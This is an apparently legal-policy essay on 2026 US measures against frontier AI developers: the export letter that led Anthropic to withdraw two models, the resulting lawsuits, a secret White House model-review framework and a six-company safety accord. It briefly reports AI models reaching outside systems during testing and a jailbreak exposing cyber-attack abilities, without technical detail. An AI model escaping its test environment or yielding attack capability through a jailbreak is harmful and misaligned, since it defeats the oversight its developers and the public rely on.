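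Congress may not have thought existing law covered remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

### The government's best case for acting alone and quickly

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version of events. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safety controls, that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only after the company refused.

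On those facts, the government has a respectable reason for writing to one company. When a particular product has a flaw, a regulator can deal with its maker alone, as it does when it recalls one faulty car. A public rule would take weeks and could help attackers find the flaw. Filters can fail in unexpected ways, so a block on certain topics might not have been enough. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, still considers the export order easier to defend than the supply chain designation.

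Anthropic disputes the facts. It says the tester found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the government knew about these before the release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them. If that is right, the comparison with a car recall fails, because other models with the same defect stayed on the market. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

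The nationality rule also weakens the government's case. A jailbreak is just as dangerous when used by an American criminal, whom the letter did not cover, and it is not obvious why a Canadian software developer should lose access to the model when an American one keeps it. Commerce could reply that it can regulate exports but not domestic use. That would explain the letter's scope, but it also suggests that officials were using an available law for a problem it was not designed to solve.

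### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Its developers in Canada used Anthropic's models. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sued over the order that led Anthropic to withdraw the models.

Legion filed its complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026). Legion called the harm immediate and irreparable because AI moves too fast for it to catch up after a suspension. Anthropic was not a party, and had publicly thanked the administration for working with it on a solution. No ruling in the case appears to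 have been reported by early December.

Legion argued in its complaint that using a model over the internet is not a release of technology, and that the models are "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects from government control. Its connection to Canada also helps its argument, because Canada is not one of the countries whose military intelligence services § 744.22 is meant to stop.

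The lawsuit has a serious weakness, however. Courts normally review federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from it. Legion must therefore show that Commerce either violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers.

Courts rarely accept the claim that an agency acted outside its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese shirt maker argued that Commerce had no power to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown that Commerce had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that seldom succeeds. Legion's best argument is that Commerce misread the word "release", but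 an arguable misreading may not be enough.

If Commerce has since removed the licence requirement for Legion's developers, it can also ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. Legion could answer that the department could send the same letter again, but a court might not think that likely enough to let the case continue.

### Could Anthropic claim that officials singled it out?

Anthropic's California lawsuit had five counts, none of them an equal protection claim. Given the case law, a company in its position might prefer other arguments.

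#### Olech and Engquist

When Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her house to the water supply, it demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. She believed officials were punishing her for a lawsuit she had won. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court let her class-of-one claim go ahead without relying on ill will. Justice Breyer relied on it in a separate opinion because he feared that otherwise every zoning dispute could become a constitutional case.

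Anup Engquist lost her job at the Oregon Department of Agriculture, and a jury found that her managers had singled her out for arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three, because employers routinely make subjective judgements about individuals. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a police officer who can stop only one of many speeding drivers on a busy road. The ticketed driver has no equal protection claim merely because the others were not stopped, though the officer may not choose drivers by race or religion.

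These cases concern states and their local governments, but courts hold the federal government to the same standard through the Fifth Amendment.

#### The Pentagon's exclusion

When the Pentagon chooses a supplier it acts much like an employer, so *Engquist* is a serious obstacle to an equal-treatment claim. The federal appeals court in Atlanta extended the ruling to government contractors the same year, in *Douglas Asphalt v. Qore* (2008). Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic is different because the Pentagon was telling private companies how to spend their own money. Judge Lin made a similar distinction in the free speech part of her ruling, holding that the government had used its sovereign power and not merely its power to contract.

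Anthropic would then need a rival in a similar position, and whether it has one depends on the purpose of the measure. If the purpose is to prevent sabotage, every large AI supplier is comparable and Anthropic has a strong case, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the purpose is to have tools that the military may use for anything lawful, a supplier that accepted that term is not comparable with one that refused it. The D.C. Circuit's majority in effect saw the dispute the second way, although it was not deciding an equality claim.

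The free speech claim avoids this problem because a company alleging retaliation has to prove why officials acted and does not need to point to a comparable rival. Proof that officials spared similar companies could still help show motive.

#### The export letter

The June letter gives Anthropic a better equality argument. Commerce was acting as a regulator rather than a buyer, and the letter's apparent purpose was to keep dangerous cyber abilities away from foreigners. Any model that offers the same abilities is comparable for that purpose, whoever makes it.

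Testers could compare Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by giving both models the jailbreak prompts. If both revealed the same few known vulnerabilities, the results would give Commerce no reason to restrict only one of them. Commerce would have an obvious reason if Fable 5 also wrote a working attack and GPT-5.5 could not. Mythos 5 would need its own test, since a flaw in one model is weak evidence about another. A court may never see such a comparison, although an independent evaluator could run one in days.

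Anthropic might lose even if the results were identical. Under rational-basis review, Commerce could say that it dealt first with the flaw it had heard about, or with the company that refused to fix it. The Supreme Court accepted the same argument when it upheld the rule about opticians in *Lee Optical*. Many lower courts also require an extremely close match between the claimant and those it compares itself with, and no two frontier models are exactly alike.

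Evidence of ill will would help Anthropic, though it mostly concerns other officials. In February the president threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences, and after the letter Hegseth wrote that events were proving him right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and Anthropic would have to connect his hostility, or the president's, to the decision to send the letter.

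#### How limited review hinders the claim

Courts can hear constitutional claims despite the limits on reviewing export decisions. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though the statute prevented ordinary review of his dismissal. By the same reasoning, a court could hear Anthropic's equality claim.

The limits on judicial review still weaken Anthropic's case considerably. Anthropic has good arguments that Commerce misread its regulations, failed to explain itself and ignored milder measures, but the export statute mostly keeps courts from hearing them. Courts can hear the equality argument, but the government needs only a plausible reason for treating Anthropic differently.

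Evidence is also a problem, because the Bureau does not publish its "is informed" letters and a company cannot easily find out whether its rivals have received one. Commerce could say that the details of a cyber vulnerability are classified, and a judge may be reluctant to examine an intelligence assessment as closely as a zoning decision. In the California case, by contrast, the government filed its whole record on the § 3252 designation on the court's public docket, and one of Anthropic's best arguments was that the record was thin.

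An EU court applying the *Arcelor* test would put more of the burden on the government. It would ask what objective difference between the models explained the restriction and what evidence officials had when they imposed it, though it would allow them some discretion on security matters.

### Firms left off the partner list

The later letter introduced a new distinction between trusted partners and everyone else. Two hypothetical cybersecurity companies, Linden and Maple, both use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in hospital software, and they have the same safeguards and the same number of foreign engineers. Commerce lists Linden, so its engineers can go back to work, but leaves out Maple.

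The companies are comparable if the list is meant to identify users who will not misuse the model or pass it on. Commerce could justify treating them differently if Linden had passed a security inspection that Maple had not. It would have a much weaker reason if Linden was on the list only because it was already a large customer or had contacts in the department. A legitimate concern for speed might excuse starting with companies officials already knew, but that excuse weakens each month the list stays closed.

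Maple would struggle to sue, because judging who is trustworthy is the kind of individual assessment that *Engquist* protects, and the export statute blocks most ordinary complaints about unexplained decisions. The licence requirement was also addressed to Anthropic, so Maple would normally depend on Anthropic to apply for a licence on its behalf. A developer whose rival is on the list could therefore have to rely on a supplier with little reason to use its political influence for a small customer.

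Philipsen and colleagues' approach to scarce permits would solve most of this. Commerce could publish its criteria for trusted partners, let any company apply and explain any refusal, all without disclosing the flaw. The approach also requires an authority to admit as many firms as it reasonably can, which is harder here because each additional partner gives attackers another possible way in. Maple could still learn from published criteria what to improve, and officials could cite them if a rejected company alleged favouritism.

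### The TikTok statute, which named one company and survived

Congress can also name a company in a law. The 2024 law against TikTok, which the president later declined to enforce, applied directly to the app and its owner, ByteDance. The law covered other apps controlled by a foreign adversary only if the president designated them after a public notice and a report to Congress. TikTok complained that it had not received the same process.

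The D.C. Circuit rejected the equal protection claim in December 2024, along with TikTok's other constitutional objections. The majority assumed that the strictest test for laws restricting speech applied and held that the statute passed it. The judges gave weight to the years that Congress and the executive had spent investigating the platform and considering TikTok's proposals for reducing the risk.

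TikTok also argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a statute that punishes a named person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The court held that the law was not a punishment, because it aimed to prevent a future risk and let ByteDance sell the app. It had used similar reasoning in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), when it upheld a statute that removed a Russian company's antivirus software from federal computers.

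In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered only the free speech challenge and unanimously upheld the law under a less demanding test. It held that TikTok's scale, its vulnerability to control by a foreign adversary and the amount of sensitive data it collected justified treating it differently from other platforms. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

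That caution limits how much the case helps the government against Anthropic. ByteDance was subject to Chinese law, and the government feared that Beijing could use the company to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. Kaspersky had a similar connection with Russia. Anthropic is an American company, and nobody has accused it of answering to a foreign power. A contract term distinguished it from its rivals in March, and in June the distinction was a flaw that Anthropic says was not unique to it.

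Anthropic also had less procedural protection than TikTok, a Chinese-owned app that Congress regarded as a threat. TikTok knew for years that the government was worried, and both houses of Congress voted on a public text. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its contract, and the export letter reached the company without public notice or a published explanation. A statute aimed at one company must also satisfy the ban on bills of attainder, which applies to legislatures but not to letters from a department.

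The TikTok law included a way to deal with similar apps later, which made it easier to argue that Congress was regulating a kind of risk and had started with the clearest case. Commerce could have defended its restriction in a similar way by publishing the capability or flaw that triggered the June letter and applying the same test to every model. If GPT-5.5 had produced the same results, Commerce would have had to restrict it too or explain why not.

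Rozenshtein similarly argues that Congress should create a licensing framework with real standards and a defined process. Amodei had called for something similar in an essay days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessments showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

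## The White House framework and accord with six AI companies

The export letter to Anthropic came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that expressly did not authorise licensing of AI models. The order asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. Officials then wrote a framework for these reviews and have kept it secret. In September, six companies also signed a short public accord on safety. Neither arrangement formally imposes a legal duty, so a company that objects to one of them has trouble finding anything to challenge.

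### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Under its text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Other officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that took part would be able to:

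- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) provides that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing that version after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks.

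Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days run until the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may be the model's only users. The order also leaves "trusted partner" undefined. News reports often described the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, and other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute. The institute prefers this voluntary approach because it needs no new legal authority. The order added a classified test for deciding which models matter most and gave the government a part in choosing a model's first customers.

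The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about several companies' models could attract attackers.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the export letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. The company said the government had asked for the limited release and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump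 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which collects these statements, describes the episode as the start of government approval for public releases.

The government made this request five weeks before it finished the framework, so OpenAI could not have known what would satisfy officials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the launch, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Its author meant this literally and thought even the administration did not know which safety standards would satisfy it.

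Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI's statement mentions only sharing information about them, whereas Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted them. A government that approves each customer is much closer to running a licensing system than one that only receives a list. Government records, described below, support Stratfor's version. They include messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model, the earliest dated 25 June, the day before the launch.

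### A framework that most developers have not read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. An official confirmed a meeting with industry for the next day but did not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

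In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy helps the largest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework contains. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

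#### The request for the documents

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch now chooses, without legislation, which companies can release their products and which customers get them. In mid-September the group narrowed its request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

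On 30 October the government listed what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes three kinds of record, 60 pages in all:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers about authority;
- 28 messages, 46 pages in total, naming trusted partners. The government explained that it had derived these names from confidential customer lists.

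Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority. The government pointed to the May draft, which is older than the order. Officials may have found a legal basis, but if so, they have not disclosed it outside the government.

### The accord of 29 September

The second arrangement is public. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

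According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
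3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start".

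#### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
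| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | January 2027 |

The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025.

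Hiring an auditor by a certain date is a modest commitment, since the schedule sets no date for the auditor to start or finish. The last item is only an aim. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no penalties for missing a date.

Breaking the promises could still have legal consequences. The FTC can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about its controls. Someone injured by a model might also cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. These risks are greatest for a company that falsely claims to have complied. A company that openly abandons the accord, as any of the six is free to do, would face little more than bad publicity.

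### When a request becomes coercion

Governments may try to persuade companies, but the U.S. Constitution limits their power to threaten them. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with gun groups. According to the National Rifle Association, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring such groups. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the association's free speech claim go ahead, holding that an official may not use the threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress speech, even through a private company.

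Lower courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. These factors give a mixed result in OpenAI's case.

| | Suggests coercion | Suggests cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Words | No public record of what officials said | OpenAI described a request |
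| Power | Commerce had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models with one letter | The order authorises no compulsory approval |
| Perception | Altman called the limited launch "bad news" | OpenAI had shared models with the government since 2024 and favoured mandatory evaluations |
| Consequences | The Anthropic letter showed what could happen | No known threat against OpenAI |

The Center for American Progress argues that the export letter was an implicit threat to every other developer, which is a reasonable inference. A court would want more evidence, because a company can feel pressure from what happened to a rival without any official having threatened it. Messages between officials and OpenAI would probably settle whether there was a threat. If an official mentioned the Anthropic letter while asking for a delay, the request would look much more like Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's.

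The free speech argument is harder to make. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group because of its views, whereas the government apparently wanted to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. A court might also find that releasing a model is not speech, and that officials were regulating what the model does. *Vullo* would apply much more directly if officials made a release depend on how a model answers political questions. The Center for American Progress fears secret demands of that kind but offers no evidence that officials have made them.

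If courts did treat a release as speech and found the process compulsory, the government would have serious difficulty defending it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system because it did not guarantee a quick decision by a judge. Under *Freedman*, a censor must act within a short fixed period, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. The executive order limits the government's own access to 30 days, but it sets no limit for the trusted-partner stage and gives judges no role.

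#### Who could bring the claim

OpenAI has shown no sign of wanting to sue a government with so much power over it. A customer who lost access would have to show that the government caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and the users could not trace particular decisions to the officials.

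A GPT-5.6 customer would have better evidence, because OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request. But the limited launch lasted only 12 days, so a judge would probably call a case about it moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to affect the same person again. A regular customer of new models might meet the second condition, because the withheld messages about trusted partners continue until 17 September, which suggests that the practice outlasted GPT-5.6.

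### Can the government use criteria that a developer has never seen?

FOIA requires agencies to publish their rules and general policies even if no one requests them. If an agency fails to publish a rule in the Federal Register when it should, the rule may not adversely affect anyone who did not have "actual and timely notice" of it. A similar provision covers policies that agencies must make available to the public in other ways.

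*Morton v. Ruiz* (1974) illustrates the rule. Ramon Ruiz and his wife, members of the Papago tribe in Arizona, lived about 15 miles from their reservation. When a strike closed the mine where he worked, they applied for federal assistance. The Bureau of Indian Affairs refused because its internal manual limited the aid to people living on reservations. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Bureau could not rely on an unpublished restriction to deny them benefits.

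Under this rule, the government could probably hold the AI framework's terms against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which read a draft and so had at least some notice. Oddly, a small developer that never saw the framework has better protection, because the government cannot rely on secret terms against it. Suppose such a developer, Aspen, releases a model above the secret cyber threshold without consulting anyone. Officials could not lawfully penalise it for skipping the review, both because the order makes the review voluntary and because Aspen could not have known that its model was covered.

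This protection has two gaps. FOIA's publication duty does not cover properly classified information, so the thresholds may stay secret. Officials could also use the thresholds without admitting it. If the Commerce Department sent Aspen an export letter like Anthropic's the day after the release, the letter would cite export law and not the framework, even if the classified test had prompted it.

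#### Is the framework properly exempt?

The government's reasons for withholding the seven-page framework look weaker than its reasons for withholding the test results or the customer lists. It relies on three exemptions.

- *National security.* This exemption covers only classified information. In August the framework was reportedly unclassified. If officials have classified it since Protect Democracy's request, the rules on classification require the personal involvement of a senior official, document by document.
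- *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.* Congress protected information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A procedure for reviewing models, which the government wrote, fits that description badly, though an attached list of vulnerabilities would fit it well.
- *Internal deliberation and legal advice.* This exemption lets officials discuss options freely before they decide. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it does not protect final opinions that operate as an agency's working law. The August announcement described the framework as finished. Officials also showed it to companies with their own interests in the result, which makes it harder to call internal.

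National security is the government's strongest ground, despite the contradiction, because judges tend to defer to officials on it. But FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government maintains that it cannot release a single passage, which is hard to believe of a text that presumably explains how to apply. A judge can read the document privately to check this claim.

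### Is there anything a court could review?

Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks the documents and does not challenge the lawfulness of the reviews. Courts are well placed to decide that dispute because FOIA makes the government justify withholding records and lets the judge consider the matter afresh. A challenge to the review system would face several obstacles.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review an agency's conduct only once the agency has taken final action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A voluntary framework has no legal consequences on its face. Courts cannot review the president's order under the Act because the U.S. Supreme Court does not treat the president as an agency.

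A developer could answer that the framework is compulsory in practice. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed and set aside a guidance document on pollution monitoring because officials treated it as binding in the field, although the agency had described it as non-binding. A developer would need similar evidence, such as repeated cases of companies receiving export letters after skipping the review. So far the Anthropic letter is the only known example, and it predates the framework.

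If a court did reach the merits, the legality objection would be strong. Just Security observes that the order cites no statute and that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system without one. The government can therefore defend the system only by insisting that developers are free to refuse, which makes it harder to punish a developer that refuses.

The government is asking a few AI companies to follow terms that no law imposes, whereas in the TikTok letters it promised a few companies that it would not enforce a law that bound them. In both cases officials, acting without Congress, changed what selected companies had to do, and outsiders struggled to find a decision they could challenge.

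A developer's simplest option is to decline to take part and release its model. If nothing happens, the framework is voluntary in practice. If the government retaliates, the developer will have a concrete decision to challenge in court, though export law restricts what a judge can consider. Few companies will want to take this risk with a new model whose launch may be worth billions of dollars.

### Can rivals agree on safety standards?

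The six signatories compete with one another, and the accord commits them to regular meetings on common standards. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement can violate the Act even if the president signs it in the White House.

In the 1930s large oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to stop small refiners from selling it cheaply. They argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged the programme, which grew out of Roosevelt's attempt to stabilise the industry. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld their convictions. It held that the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programme or tacitly approved it, because they had not used the specific procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity.

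Ferguson's place on the task force therefore gives the companies some practical reassurance but no legal protection. The current administration is unlikely to prosecute them over its own accord. A later one could, and competitors and customers can sue for three times their losses whatever position the government takes.

How much this matters depends on what the companies agree at their meetings.

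| If all six agree to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Hire an auditor, each choosing its own | Low, since they still compete in the same way |
| Use the same minimum safety tests | Usually low, but higher if the tests exclude rivals without a good technical reason |
| Tell one another their release dates | Substantial, because rivals could coordinate launches |
| Hold back new models for the same period | High, because this limits what customers can buy |
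| Refuse to deal with developers that have not signed | High, because this is a boycott |

The published terms fall mostly in the first two rows. The minimum standards due in January deserve the most attention because the White House statement does not make clear whether each company sets its own minimum or all six share one.

A good safety reason would not necessarily make a riskier agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, since Congress had decided in favour of it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the September summit followed suggestions from technology executives to slow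 frontier development. If the six companies agreed to slow down, this precedent would be their main legal problem. Defenders could argue that a short pause to fix a known flaw improves a product and does not replace competition, but nobody has tested that argument for AI.

Companies can also use standards to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a private fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit at its annual meeting. They won by 394 votes to 390. The U.S. Supreme Court held that many governments' routine adoption of the association's code as law did not make them immune from antitrust liability. A developer of open models could make a similar complaint if the six companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, wrote standards that only closed models can meet and those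 standards later became law, as the accord suggests they might.

#### The supervised route

In Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, Congress lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" between competitors that need to cooperate on national defence. Companies that act within such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, under strict conditions.

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
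2. The official consults the attorney general and the FTC chair, announces the meetings in the Federal Register, and generally opens them to interested people.
3. The attorney general finds in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and publishes the finding.
4. The government supervises the meetings and keeps records. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

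The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let rival companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic. The administration does not appear to have used section 708 for the accord.

The procedure fits agreements about AI fairly well. Officials could close the parts of a meeting that dealt with classified vulnerabilities. A small developer could attend the rest, and everyone could read the finished agreement. The procedure would take months, and the government would have to explain publicly why ordinary competition could not produce safe models. That effort is hardly worthwhile for promises to hire auditors, but the procedure would be the only reasonably safe course for a joint decision to delay models.

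### Incumbent advantage against speed and secrecy

Critics say the framework protects the companies that helped write it. Three of the leading developers read a draft and learned what officials worry about. Just Security argues that the leading developers can use the partnership to present themselves as responsible and keep competitors out. It cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners and told clients to approach the agencies early. Companies without a Washington office are at a disadvantage if selection depends on contact with officials instead of a published standard.

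The advantage resembles that of a place in a financial sandbox, though it may be larger for trusted partners. A security company that gets a new model weeks before its rivals can find weaknesses in its customers' systems that the rivals cannot yet see. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical political example in which officials secretly approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's.

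Part of the charge is weaker than it looks, because the review delays only the companies that take part. OpenAI lost 12 days of general sales with GPT-5.6, and a smaller competitor with a finished model could have launched during that time. Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, officials had some reason to invite fewer open-source companies, because a developer that publishes its model cannot limit it to a few partners. Those companies still need to know whether the framework covers them.

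The government has a good case for keeping some of the material confidential. Anyone who knew the cyber tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could infer which kinds of attack worry the NSA. A list of partners would identify hospitals or banks that were still repairing their systems. The case for speed is also reasonable, at least for June, because models with unusual hacking abilities were arriving within weeks of one another and an ordinary public rule takes many months.

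Neither argument supports keeping the whole framework secret in December. The emergency that justified acting before rules existed has passed, and officials have had a finished text since 31 July. They could publish the procedure and keep the tests in a classified annex. Developers would then know who can apply, what access the government wants, how long each stage lasts and what makes a company a trusted partner. The EU's Code of Practice shows that a voluntary arrangement can work when any provider can read it before deciding whether to sign, though the Code contains no classified tests.
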